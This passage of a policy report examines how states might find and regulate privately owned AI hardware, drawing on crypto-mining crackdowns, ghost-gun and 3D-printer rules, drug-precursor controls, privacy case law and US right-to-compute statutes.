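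Wasil and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect methods so that one covers the weaknesses of another. If a second test had the same error rates as the first but made unrelated mistakes, both tests would flag about 900 clusters and 1,000 innocent homes, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be true. This would not hold for heat and electricity readings, because a house with electric heating could set off both.

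Purchase records would work better alongside the original test, since they don't depend on how warm the house is. Suppose officials had a list of 10,000 people who had each bought several high-end cards, and 500 of them had undeclared clusters. Applying the original test to everyone on the list would produce 475 true alarms and 95 false ones. Even an incomplete list could therefore be valuable, though the state would miss every cluster whose owner was not on it.

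### What searches for cryptocurrency miners have found

Electricity is a cryptocurrency miner's main running cost, and most modern bitcoin miners use machines that can only mine. Many of the rules against miners are in force, so their results are much better evidence than any proposal for AI hardware. The figures below come from police, ministers and utilities, all of whom have some interest in making a campaign look successful.

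| Place and period | What officials found | Reported losses or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, 2022 to May 2026 | 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids | RM4.57 billion of power stolen from 2020 to August 2025 |
| Thailand, July 2026 | About 1,900 machines | More than ฿280 million of power stolen |
| Kuwait, April 2025 | About 100 suspected homes in one area | Power use in the area fell by 55 or 60 per cent |
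| Irkutsk region, Russia, 2025 | 200 machines on an industrial site and in three houses | More than 40 million roubles of power stolen |
| Svaneti, Georgia, 2026 | About 150 machines at six locations | $7.3 to $9.1 million a year from excessive use |

The Malaysian raid totals come from ChinaTechNews' *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026), which points out that the campaign is aimed at stolen electricity rather than cryptocurrency. Eng (2025), in *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told*, reported that miners had used power illegally at 13,827 premises. Tenaga Nasional, the national utility, keeps a database of suspected premises with their owners and tenants. It is also testing meters on the local transformers that supply groups of customers, which allow a simple check:

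missing energy = energy leaving the transformer − energy on the customers' meters

A utility can compare the electricity it supplies to an area with the total recorded by customers' meters. Wires lose a little energy, but a large gap suggests that somebody is taking power without paying. This check produces far fewer false alarms than a search for heavy users, because a household that pays for its electric heating adds nothing to the gap.

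Peninsular Malaysia had 5.56 million smart meters by 2025. Cases of electricity theft among customers with smart meters rose from 379 in 2021 to 1,900 in 2025, which the deputy prime minister attributed to better detection rather than more crime. He may be right, but the number of smart meters and the price of bitcoin also rose over the same period. The cases averaged losses of about RM8,000, compared with RM330,000 per mining site in Eng's figures, so many were probably minor thefts unrelated to mining.

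The Johor raids help show how large a home operation was when police found it. Police and the utility found 71 machines in three houses and a shop-house after the machines had used RM67,502 of stolen power in about a month. At an assumed price of RM0.50 per kWh, each building drew about 47 kW around the clock, four times as much as 16 H100s. By the same estimate, the average Malaysian raid found about 25 machines drawing 65 kW, about as much as 90 H100s.

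This is well below the size at which Scher and colleagues expect power monitoring to help. Their ratings may be too pessimistic for a country that has smart meters and looks for houses with industrial loads. But much larger sites can also go unnoticed. The Thai machines ran in warehouses for more than a year before engineers noticed unusual consumption, according to Thai Examiner's *Electricity firm lost 280 million baht in stolen power* (2026). If they used as much power as those in Johor, they drew about 5 MW, roughly the same as 7,000 H100s. MIRI would put a site of that size close to the "probably fairly easy" end of its scale. After the discovery, the prime minister told customs officials to trace how the machines had entered the country. Import records may help identify the people behind the operation, though they did not lead to its discovery.

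Kuwait, which bans cryptocurrency mining, provides the clearest evidence from ordinary homes. Times Kuwait's *MEW cuts power supply to crypto mining homes, amid legal crackdown* describes how officials identified suspects by comparing smart-meter data with typical household use. Some of the roughly 100 suspected homes in the Al-Wafrah area used up to 20 times the normal amount. GDN Online reported that the area's consumption fell by 55 per cent after the raids, while Arab Times' *Kuwait saves 15M dinars in energy costs with crypto mining crackdown* (2025) gave 60 per cent. Neither figure includes a comparison with another area, but a change in weather is unlikely to halve demand in a week, so the raids evidently removed a large load. Some miners reportedly considered moving to countries where mining is legal.

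In Georgia, the problem was unmetered electricity. People in mountainous Svaneti receive free electricity, and Qazinform's *Georgia launches crackdown on illegal crypto mining* reports that the government now plans to install meters and limit the free allowance. The Mestia district used about 133 million kWh in 2025. The 150 seized machines would have used about 3 per cent of that if they drew 2.6 kW each, as in Johor. Either most of the miners escaped the raids or much of the high consumption had other causes, such as heating.

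### What survived the crackdowns

Russia has come closest to licensing home computing by electricity use. Since November 2024, individuals can mine cryptocurrency without registering if they use no more than 6,000 kWh a month, and anyone above that limit must register as a business. The limit equals a constant load of about 8 kW. Sixteen H100s in constant use would exceed it, but four gaming cards would use little more than a quarter of it. The rule is simple to check because electricity companies already meter consumption, though meter readings don't distinguish miners from other heavy users.

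Russia has also banned mining altogether in some regions short of power, including the south of Irkutsk region from April 2025. CNews' *Полиция изъяла 200 устройств для добычи криптовалюты у черного майнера* (2026) describes a property manager there who ran mining machines from June to December 2025. He passed some off as ordinary industrial activity and put others in three private houses, with connections that bypassed the meters. The electricity supplier helped police find them, but only after several months.

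China tried to ban bitcoin mining nationwide in 2021. Some regions had already acted, and Inner Mongolia opened a telephone line for reporting miners. In Zhejiang province, officials used internet addresses to identify suspected organisations. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China's share of global bitcoin mining fell from about 44 per cent in May 2021 to zero in July, but was back to about 22 per cent by September. Their method locates miners by internet address, which can be misleading, and the sudden recovery suggests that many had hidden their location in the meantime. The ban probably closed or drove out the largest sites but left a substantial covert industry.

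Iran has licensed cryptocurrency miners since 2019. It banned all mining for about four months in 2021 because of power cuts, and President Hassan Rouhani said that year that about 85 per cent of the country's mining was unlicensed. Cheap electricity gave people a strong reason to mine without a licence. Malaysia's raids have not ended mining there. Astro Awani's *48 mesin bitcoin dirampas di Seri Iskandar* reported that police seized another 48 machines in November 2026.

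### Why home AI machines would be harder to find

Searches for miners mostly succeeded where the miners stole electricity or used enormous amounts of it. Miners earn more by adding machines and running them all day, and stealing power increases their profit further. The Johor syndicate made an estimated RM80,000 to RM100,000 a month. Someone who runs a downloaded model for their own use has no such reason to expand, and would probably pay for the electricity. Checking for missing energy would reveal nothing in that person's home, and comparing its electricity use with that of typical homes would reveal very little.

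Cryptocurrency mining produces a steady load day and night, which stands out in a home because household use normally falls overnight. Training also produces a steady load while it lasts, so a long run on a cluster of 16 H100s might be visible in a home's meter readings. In a small office or workshop, the same cluster's 11.2 kW would look unremarkable. Running a model draws power only while somebody is using it, which looks like an evening of video games in a meter reading.

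Miners also have to connect to a network to receive their coins, which gave the officials in Zhejiang a connection to trace, but a home AI machine can work offline indefinitely.

Even after finding the machines, police would have more trouble proving a violation with AI hardware than with bitcoin miners. A bitcoin machine is strong evidence of mining because it has no other use. Tom's Hardware's *Mexican cartel's crypto farm seized in mountain raid* describes the nearest case to AI hardware, a raid in Mexico in which police seized 300 GPUs connected to a hydroelectric supply. An officer who found four graphics cards in a spare room would have to examine the files on the computer to learn whether their owner had trained a model, run one or only played games.

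## Enforcement, and what controls on other homemade goods achieved

Once officials find a machine that its owner should have declared, they need a lawful way to deal with it and evidence to justify each step. No state appears to have such a procedure for home AI hardware. MIRI's draft agreement comes closest, but no state has adopted it. It also places duties on governments, so each would need its own law before police could fine or charge anyone. Scher and colleagues point to the 1998 US statute that put the Chemical Weapons Convention into domestic law as an example.

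### From a warning letter to a prosecution

A workable procedure would probably start with the mildest step, as tax authorities often do.

| Step | What officials would do | What they would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Write to the owner and set a deadline for declaring | Some reason to think the owner has enough hardware |
| Amnesty or buy-back | Accept late declarations without penalty, or pay for chips | Nothing, because the owner comes forward |
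| Inspection | Count the chips and examine the links between them | Consent, or grounds for a warrant |
| Seizure | Take or seal the chips | That they are over the limit or are evidence of an offence |
| Supervised site | Move the chips and give the owner remote access | That the chips form a cluster over the limit |
| Fine | Charge a set sum | That the owner failed to declare, perhaps without proof of intent |
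| Prosecution | Take the owner to court | That the owner knew of the limit and broke it anyway |

Sending a notice costs little and is far less intrusive than a visit, which matters when most suspects are innocent. The meter test described earlier would wrongly flag about 100,000 homes. A notice would also help in a later case, since an owner who had received it couldn't easily claim ignorance of the rule. But it would warn people who intend to hide their hardware.

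The 120 days that MIRI's draft gives governments to consolidate clusters would be a natural period for an amnesty. A buy-back would also pay owners for the hardware they hand in, and its cost would depend almost entirely on where the limit is set. If a country had 1,000 private clusters of about 16 H100s each, buying them at mid-2025 prices would cost about $500 million. Buying 12 million high-end gaming cards at $2,000 each would cost $24 billion, and many sellers would spend the money on newer cards unless shops had stopped selling them.

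Inspectors would then have to establish the size of the cluster. Seventeen H100s in one room exceed the draft's limit even without cables between them, because chips in the same place count together. Hardware in two places is harder to assess. If someone keeps 12 H100s at home and 12 in a workshop across town, each set is legal on its own. To count them as one cluster, officials would need records from the machines or the network showing that the two sets worked together.

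The draft also forbids dividing chips up, or moving them between sites, to escape monitoring. Officials would have to prove that purpose, and dates would help. If the owner kept the 24 chips in one room until the week after the notice arrived, the timing would suggest evasion. A state could avoid having to prove purpose by counting all the chips one person owns, wherever they are, and using sales records to prove the total. But that rule would miss people who pool their machines, and it would burden companies with small, unconnected offices.

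Police can usually hold hardware as evidence, but a long seizure costs owners money even if they turn out to have obeyed the law. If the price of computing power falls 30 per cent a year, as Scott Alexander estimates, a $500,000 cluster would lose about $150,000 in value during a year-long case.

MIRI's option of moving small clusters to a larger data centre, where their owners could use them remotely, would avoid some of that loss. *If Anyone Builds It* explains that the government would not take ownership of the chips. Officials would have to prove only that the cluster was too big, regardless of the owner's plans for it. This is a fairly mild remedy for someone with 20 H100s. It would suit 50 gaming cards less well, because few data centres could house them without rebuilding the cards, and their owners could no longer plug monitors into them.

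Fines are easier to impose than criminal penalties but hard to set at the right level. An early version of California's 3D-printer bill allowed up to $25,000 for each violation. That is about 5 per cent of the price of 16 H100s, so it would hardly deter somebody who could afford them, but it is more than 12 times the launch price of one RTX 5090.

### Proving intent

Criminal cases would usually depend on what the owner knew or intended, and hardware alone is weak evidence of either. Under MIRI's draft, AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This presumption spares governments an argument about motive that neither side could win. It would be a poor rule for individuals, because it would treat a university team that miscounted its FLOP as if it were trying to build superintelligence.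 American courts also don't let juries simply presume criminal intent.

A better offence would be knowingly exceeding a limit. The slowness of small machines would help the prosecutor prove knowledge. Sixteen H100s, worth half a million dollars, would need about 73 days to reach even the draft's limit on further training of an existing model, and nobody would run them that long by accident. The prosecutor would still need logs or saved copies of the model to prove how much training took place.

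California's gun laws set a lower standard for civil claims than for crimes, and a state could do the same for people who supply AI hardware. According to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), it is a crime in California to knowingly or wilfully cause or help someone else to make guns unlawfully. Recklessness is enough for a civil claim, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the same bill (2026). Under similar rules, a workshop that built a 60-card system for a customer who refused to explain its purpose might have to pay damages, though a jury might not convict its owner.

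### Homemade guns and the 2022 rule

American law treats one part of a gun, its frame or receiver, as the firearm. For years, companies sold kits with a nearly finished frame. Because the frame was unfinished, they did not have to put a serial number on it or check the buyer's background. In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued a rule that treated many of these kits as firearms. Since August 2022, their sellers have had to get federal licences, put serial numbers on the parts and run background checks. They must also record their sales, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok*.

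Kit makers, gun owners and a gun-rights group argued that the Gun Control Act of 1968 did not give ATF this power. In March 2025 the Supreme Court rejected their challenge by seven votes to two in Bondi v. VanDerStok. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) explains that the majority found the Act covered at least some kits. Roll Call's *Supreme Court upholds federal regulation of ‘ghost guns’* (2025) quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch's reasoning that an "ordinary person, using ordinary tools, can finish the frame in minutes". Kits that take special tools or expertise may fall outside the rule.

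The Court did not decide whether the rule was constitutional. The Daily Record's *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, judge rules* (2026) reports that Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, held on 17 August 2026 that the rule violated the right to bear arms and was too vague. He blocked it only for the company Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, and the government can appeal. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Gun-Rights Group Asks Judge To Stick With Ruling* reports that another federal judge ruled against Delaware's ban on unfinished frames in September, and that the state has asked her to reconsider.

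O'Connor objected that ATF's rule was vague because the agency had left itself to decide when raw material became a regulated part (Clements, 2026, *Federal judge strikes down Biden-era ‘ghost gun’ restrictions*). MIRI's open-ended definition of AI chips could face the same objection. A limit in H100-equivalents is much safer because an owner can work out in advance whether a machine exceeds it.

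### What happened to recoveries

The evidence on the kit rule consists of guns that police recovered, usually at crime scenes, and reported. ATF counted about 1,600 homemade guns in 2017, more than 19,000 in 2021 and 27,490 in 2023. The Smoking Gun, a campaign site, gives ATF's total for 2022 and 2023 together:

recoveries in 2022 = 54,722 − 27,490 = 27,232

growth in 2023 = 27,490 ÷ 27,232 − 1 ≈ 0.9 per cent

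Recoveries grew by roughly 40 per cent in 2022 and then almost stopped growing, which agrees with the growth of less than 1 per cent reported by The Trace (2025), a newsroom that covers gun violence. The timing is consistent with the rule having slowed the growth, but the national count has no comparison group. Police had also become better at recognising these guns, so the rise before 2022 probably looks steeper than it was. Kits that people bought before August 2022 remained in circulation.

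Local figures point in different directions.

| Place | Change in homemade guns recovered | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| California | Down more than 23 per cent from 2021 to 2023 | Other crime guns fell much less |
| Baltimore | From more than 500 in 2022 to 309 in 2024 | None |
| Chicago | Steady at about 400 a year after a state law of 2022 | None |

The California figure, from The Trace (2024), is the most persuasive of the three because it allows for the general fall in gun crime. But California also passed strict laws of its own, so the federal rule can't account for the whole change. The other figures come from ABC News (2025) and the Chicago Tribune (2025). Chicago's results suggest that Baltimore's may not hold elsewhere.

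The rule seems to have worked best against people who would buy a kit online and finish it in an evening. The National Criminal Justice Association reports that the vast majority of the 92,000 homemade guns recovered between 2017 and 2023 came from kits, so the rule covered the main source. But The Trace checked 12 online sellers known for kits and found at least four still offering them, probably in breach of the rule.

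More determined makers could 3D-print their guns. Everytown for Gun Safety, a gun-control campaign group, found that recoveries of guns from one leading kit maker, Polymer80, fell 43 per cent between 2022 and 2024, while 3D-printed guns became more common. Its data covered nearly 350,000 guns from more than 50 cities, according to WBHM's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes*. Recoveries of all guns also fell over those years, so the rule and the lawsuits against kit sellers account for only part of the 43 per cent. The group gives the example of an 18-year-old in San Jose who had two printers in his bedroom and 27 finished or nearly finished guns.

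Former ATF officials who favour tighter rules argue in the Washington Examiner's *Why law enforcement fears new ‘ghost gun’ bans won’t stop the surge* that ghost gun bans do little unless prosecutors also pursue people who carry or traffic the guns. Chicago's steady numbers are consistent with that but don't prove it.

### Laws on 3D printers

The shift to printing has led some states to regulate 3D printers themselves. This makes the printers the closest parallel to home AI hardware, because most people who own one have no interest in the dangerous use.

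| State | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Background checks on people who buy printers | Bill of January 2025, in committee when reported |
| New York | Gun-blocking technology in new printers | Law signed in May 2026, with the requirement due in 2029 or later |
| California | Gun-blocking technology in new printers | Law signed in September 2026, but the requirement is not yet active |
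| Washington | Gun-blocking technology in new printers | Bill, in committee in January 2026 |
| Colorado | Ban on knowingly printing working guns or parts | Law of 2026 |

New York's background-check bill for 3D printer purchases would give the state 15 days to vet each buyer, according to Tom's Hardware's *New York proposes background checks for 3D printer purchases*. A similar bill failed to leave committee in 2023. New York's blocking law would require software that compares each design with a library of gun parts and rejects close matches. The process begins with a panel of experts, and Los Angeles Times' *In California and New York, a push to take aim at guns* (2026) reports that the state can postpone the requirement if the panel finds it isn't feasible.

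California's law, AB 2047, depends even more on technology that doesn't exist yet. *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (Governor of California, 2026) lists it among ten gun bills signed on 26 September. According to *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026), nothing happens under the final text until ASTM International, a standards body, publishes a standard for blocking technology. The state's justice department must then decide whether the standard shows that blocking is feasible, publish rules within 24 months, and wait another year. The sales restriction might not begin until mid-2032 if a standard appeared on 1 July 2029, the last day on which officials must look for one, and it may never begin if no standard appears.

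Legislators removed much of the bill as it moved through the legislature, including the $25,000 penalties. Thubron's *California passes bill requiring gun-blocking software in 3D printers* describes a version that would also have made it a misdemeanour to disable the software with intent to make guns. A hobbyist who replaced the software for another reason would not have committed that offence.

The final law also exempts every printer that people already own, according to TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing*. The same article warns that ordinary tubes, brackets and levers can resemble gun parts, so blocking software may stop legitimate jobs, and that it may miss altered designs. Hackaday's *Washington State Bill Seeks To Add Firearms Detection To 3D Printers* (2026) adds that a printed gun still requires metal parts such as a barrel, and a lot of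 time. These laws are too new to have results. Colorado's narrower approach doesn't burden other printer owners, but prosecutors must prove what the maker knew.

### Limits on drug ingredients

Controls on methamphetamine ingredients have a longer record, and researchers have studied their effects more rigorously. The drug's makers have often relied on ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also found in cold and asthma medicines. American authorities have restricted both wholesale supply and retail sales.

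In 1995 federal agents shut down two suppliers that may have provided more than half of the ingredients used to make methamphetamine nationwide. In 2009 the economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia published a study comparing drug prices, hospital records and arrests before and after the operation.

| Measure | Change after the 1995 operation |
|---|---|
| Price | Tripled |
| Purity | Fell from 90 to 20 per cent |
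| Hospital admissions | Fell 50 per cent |
| Admissions for treatment | Fell 35 per cent |
| Use among people arrested | Fell 55 per cent |

The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests had nearly done so within 18 months. The study found no substantial fall in violent or property crime. Such large and sudden changes are hard to explain without the operation, even though there was no unaffected region for comparison. The operation hurt the large producers, who then found other suppliers.

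From 2004, states began to put cold medicines behind the counter, and since 2006 federal law has made shops check buyers' identities, keep a log and limit quantities. Dobkin, Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg used the states' different starting dates to compare places with and without the rules. In 2014 they estimated that the rules cut the number of home methamphetamine laboratories by 36 per cent, but they found no clear fall in consumption. Large producers, many of them in Mexico, did not depend on American pharmacies and kept supplying users. The rules did protect neighbours and children from fires and toxic waste.

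Even the fall in laboratories was partly temporary. American police reported about 24,000 laboratory incidents in 2004, about 7,000 in 2007 and about 15,000 in 2010, as small makers found ways around the purchase limits. Oregon required a prescription from 2006. Incidents there fell by more than 90 per cent from their peak and stayed low, though nearby states without that rule also saw large falls. The stricter rule probably helped, but it also meant that people with colds had to see a doctor to get the medicine.

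### How AI hardware compares

Four features help to explain these results. They make large private clusters easier for a state to control, but mostly make single machines harder to control.

| Feature | Gun kits | Home methamphetamine | Private cluster above 16 H100s | One home AI machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Nearly finished frame | Ephedrine or pseudoephedrine | Dozens of costly chips | One common graphics card |
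| Distinctive product | Yes, an unnumbered gun | Yes | Partly | No |
| Visible harm | Yes, at crime scenes | Yes, in fires and hospitals | Hard to trace | Hard to trace |
| Few lawful uses | Yes | No, but patients need small amounts | Some | Very many |

Both the kit rule and the medicine rules worked mainly by making one hard-to-replace item more difficult to buy, and both became less effective where makers could find a substitute. Nobody can print a substitute for a modern processor at home, so this approach suits AI hardware better than guns. Suppliers of drug ingredients could also be replaced within months, whereas a rival chip factory takes years to build. A restriction on wholesale sales of AI chips should therefore stay effective for longer than the 1995 operation did.

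That advantage applies only to new chips, since the cards people already own would keep working. Drug makers, by contrast, need constant supplies, which is why the price tripled so quickly in 1995. The models are not scarce either once their weights are public.

A distinctive product makes prosecution simpler, since a bitcoin machine or a gun without a serial number can be most of the evidence in a case. Twenty H100s in a garage would at least prompt questions, unlike four gaming cards.

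Visible harm helps a state find makers and judge whether its rules work. Researchers could study gun kits because police recover guns, and methamphetamine because users end up in hospital. The recipient of a fraudulent message written by an AI model usually can't tell whether the model ran on a home computer or a cloud service. A state could therefore restrict graphics cards for ten years and still have no data showing whether it had prevented any harm.

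Lawful uses largely determine how strict a rule can be. An unfinished gun frame has almost no use except to become a gun, so ATF could treat it as one. Cold medicine has millions of lawful users, but each needs only a little, so a quantity limit separates most patients from most methamphetamine makers. A quantity limit could also work for AI chips, since few households have any use for 17 H100s. It fails for a single gaming card, because playing games and running a model with its safeguards removed require the same amount of hardware.

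A licence for single cards would also tend to deter casual users more than serious criminals. In the gun and drug cases, the rules affected casual makers most, while determined ones changed method or supplier. Casual users of home AI are mostly hobbyists and students, who would give up or apply for the licence. Someone planning a serious crime would have a strong reason to buy an old card from a stranger instead.

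## Privacy, property and the dispute over surveillance

A state that required a licence for even a single graphics card would have to look inside homes to enforce the rule, because one card is hard to detect from outside. No court appears to have ruled on a search for AI hardware, but courts have ruled on heat cameras, electricity meters and home inspections, which are most of the methods a state would use.

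### Searches of American homes

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Police normally need a warrant to search a home. To get one, they must show a judge probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime there. Many disputes are therefore about whether a method counts as a search.

In January 1992, federal agents who suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana under hot lamps scanned his house in Florence, Oregon, from outside with a thermal camera. The scan showed that his garage roof and one wall were unusually warm. A judge issued a warrant based on the scan, utility bills and tips from informants, and the agents found more than 100 plants. In Kyllo v. United States (2001), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the scan was a search. The majority ruled that police need a warrant before they use a device "not in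 general public use" to learn details of a home that they could otherwise have learned only by going inside.

The government had argued that the camera measured only heat on the outside of the house and revealed nothing intimate. The majority answered that a powerful microphone also picks up only sound that has left the house, and that inside a home "all details are intimate details". The four dissenters thought heat became public once it escaped, since a neighbour might notice snow melting faster on one part of a roof.

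A thermal scan for AI hardware would be almost the same case. Police would need a warrant before the scan, although they usually scan to gather grounds for a warrant. The same reasoning would cover a sensitive microphone aimed at a house to pick up fan noise, but not a neighbour who hears the fans through the wall and telephones the police. Business premises have less protection, and the Court had earlier allowed enhanced aerial photography of an industrial complex. The exception for devices in general public use may also grow, because anyone can now buy a small thermal camera for a phone.

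Electricity data raises a harder problem. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit considered an Illinois city whose public utility recorded every home's consumption at 15-minute intervals and kept the data for up to three years. Residents could not opt out. The court held that collecting the data was a search, because appliances draw power in recognisable patterns that can reveal when people sleep, eat or go out. It added that police could use the data to identify marijuana grow lights with more confidence than a thermal camera allows, and to check many homes over many years.

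The residents lost, though EFF, a digital rights group, called the unanimous ruling a landmark. The court found the search reasonable because utility staff collected the data to run the grid, and the city had promised not to give it to police without a warrant or court order. The court also saw little risk of prosecution, since "using too much electricity is not yet a crime in Naperville".

Most of those justifications would not apply to a programme to find undeclared machines, because its purpose would be enforcement, and a limit like Russia's 6,000 kWh a month would make heavy use an offence in itself. The Seventh Circuit warned that its conclusion might change if the city took readings more often or gave police easier access. Its rulings bind federal trial courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, so other courts could decide differently.

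Monthly totals have weaker protection. In 2011 another federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, allowed police to obtain ordinary meter readings from a utility without a warrant. It relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose some of their privacy in information they voluntarily give to a business. The Naperville judges doubted that the doctrine covers smart-meter data, because people don't choose constant monitoring by choosing to have electricity. But a monthly total may be enough for officials to notice a large cluster, since 16 H100s in constant use consume more than nine times as much electricity as an average American home. Officials would want the better-protected smart-meter data to look for anything smaller.

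The third-party doctrine also makes sales records easy to obtain. The Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine in 2018 by requiring a warrant for long-term records of a mobile phone's location, but a receipt for a graphics card reveals much less about a person's life. A list of people who bought several expensive cards is therefore one of the least protected kinds of evidence, although it is also one of the more useful.

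Entering a home is the step with the most legal protection. In Camara v. Municipal Court (1967), the Supreme Court ruled that housing inspectors need a warrant if a resident refuses to let them in, though it allowed judges to approve inspections of a whole area without suspicion of any particular house. A registry might use that kind of warrant to check declared machines. A criminal search would need probable cause, and an alarm that is right about once in 106 times, as in the earlier meter data example, would fall far short of that standard.

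### The European test

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, the home and correspondence. Most methods that count as a search in the United States would count as an interference with these rights, as would many that don't, including the bulk storage of personal records. To justify an interference, the government needs a law clear enough for people to foresee how it applies, a legitimate aim such as public safety or preventing crime, and proof that the measure is "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights takes this to mean that the measure answers a pressing need and is proportionate to it.

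The number of innocent people affected matters much more under this test. In 2008 the court ruled against Britain for keeping the DNA and fingerprints of people who had not been convicted, because the policy was indiscriminate. In 2021 it decided that bulk interception of communications can be lawful, but only with safeguards such as independent approval. The seriousness of the offence matters too. In 2005 the court found that German authorities had acted disproportionately by searching a man's home and business over a speeding offence.

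| Method | Likely position in the United States | Likely position under Article 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera aimed at a home | Search that needs a warrant | Needs a clear legal basis and a specific reason |
| Smart-meter readings | Reasonable for running the grid, doubtful for policing | Screening every household would be hard to justify |
| Monthly electricity totals | Police may get them without a warrant in some courts | Needs a legal basis and limits on use |
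| Sales records | Usually available without a warrant | Easier to justify for bulk buyers than for everyone |
| Internet traffic records | Unsettled for bulk collection | Blanket retention is very hard to justify |
| Neighbour's tip | No search | No problem until officials act on it |
| Entry to a home | Warrant, or the resident's consent | Must be proportionate to the suspected offence |

The entry for internet traffic reflects a 2014 decision by the European Union's top court, which struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep records on practically everyone. In 2009, the Dutch Senate refused to make smart meters compulsory, largely because of privacy concerns.

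Proportionality could favour a state looking for a few clusters capable of training a dangerous model, because the aim is serious and the search can be narrow. It would count heavily against screening millions of homes to find people running downloaded models, especially if most of them were doing nothing harmful.

### Property and the right to compute

Privacy law limits how a state may search for hardware but doesn't give anyone a right to own it. Property law gives owners some protection. The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to compensate people when it takes their property, although courts have often treated bans on dangerous goods as regulation that requires no compensation. The European Convention on Human Rights also protects possessions but lets states control their use in the general interest. A duty to register a card would probably survive a challenge under either, but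 a duty to surrender one without payment would be much easier to challenge.

In April 2025, Montana became the first American state to enact a "right to compute", according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) bases this right on the state constitution's property and free-expression clauses. It requires government actions that restrict private ownership or use of computational resources for lawful purposes, and so infringe property and free-expression rights, to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

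The definitions matter a good deal here. "Computational resources" include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning, so the Act covers a home AI machine and the model on it. "Government actions" include permits, which would cover a licence to own a graphics card. A compelling interest is one "of the highest order" that the government can't achieve by less restrictive means. The Act gives four examples:

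- Risk policies for critical infrastructure that AI controls.
- Action against conduct that deceives or defrauds the public.
- Protection from people who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content.
- Action against nuisances from data-centre buildings and equipment.

The list of compelling interests is not exhaustive, so Montana could argue that preventing a catastrophe also qualifies. It would still have to show that its rule was narrow enough. A permit for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents might pass because it would affect very few people, but a licence for every gaming card would probably fail because nearly all of its burden would fall on lawful users.

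The Act has three main limits. It binds only state and local government, so a federal licensing requirement would still apply in Montana. It is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature could repeal it. It also protects only "lawful purposes", and the state might argue that a new ban on some kinds of training had made those kinds of training unlawful purposes. If a court accepted that argument, the Act would have little effect.

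Supporters have sometimes described the Act inaccurately. *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026), from the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, credits it with requiring a shutdown mechanism for AI systems. The enacted text requires a risk management policy for critical infrastructure, but no shutdown mechanism.

Arizona's law is narrower but deals directly with homes. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2342* (2025), which the governor approved on 18 April, forbids cities, towns and counties to restrict anyone from "lawfully accessing or using computational power" in a residence. Its definition of computational power names artificial intelligence. An earlier version of the statute protected only people who helped to run a blockchain, the shared record behind a cryptocurrency. The law would stop a city from banning a rack of AI chips in a spare bedroom, but the state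 legislature or Congress could still ban it.

| State | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Montana | Right to Compute Act | Law since April 2025 |
| Arizona | No local restrictions on lawful computing at home | Law, approved April 2025 |
| Arizona | Ban on some local taxes or fees in the same field | Bill of 2026 |
| New Hampshire | Constitutional right to use computing resources | House rejected it on 7 January 2026 |
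| New Hampshire | Right to Compute Act | Passed the House in March 2026 but did not become law |
| Ohio | Right to Compute Act | Bill, approved in committee in June 2026 |
| South Carolina | Bill similar to Montana's | In committee when reported in 2026 |

The New Hampshire amendment would have said that the right "shall not be infringed", the Second Amendment's wording on guns. The House rejected it by voice vote, according to LegiScan's *NH CACR6* (2026). Two months later the same House passed an ordinary bill with a test like Montana's, which suggests that members objected more to putting the right in the constitution than to the idea itself. That bill ended in interim study after reaching the Senate, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124* (2026). Ohio's bill must become law by 31 December 2026 or start again, because unfinished bills lapse when the session ends, according to National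 Law Review's *Ohio Lame Duck Legislative Update* (2026).

No federal right to compute appears to be in force. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws that are not "minimally burdensome". The order may not threaten a state licence for home hardware, because it listed "AI compute and data center infrastructure" among the subjects that federal officials should leave to the states, but it is unclear whether a graphics card in a house would count.

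### The surveillance argument, premise by premise

Critics of hardware control often argue that it leads to mass surveillance. Applied to home machines, the argument has five premises:

1. A machine that an individual can own could help to cause a catastrophe.
2. Punishing people afterwards is not enough, so the state must prevent the dangerous use.
3. To prevent it, the state must know who holds every machine that is capable of it.
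4. Ownership doesn't reveal use, so the state must also see what each machine is doing.
5. A government with that much knowledge and control could use it for other purposes, and nobody could easily stop it.

If all five premises are true, effective control of home hardware would itself be a serious danger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a general version of the first two in 2019, arguing that if technology ever let small groups destroy civilisation, only extremely effective policing and global governance might prevent it.

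The first premise becomes more plausible as good models get cheaper to run, but nobody has shown that it is true of today's gaming cards. Whether the second holds depends on the harm. Courts can punish fraud after the event, and most people accept that some frauds will succeed, but punishment would be of little use after an engineered pandemic.

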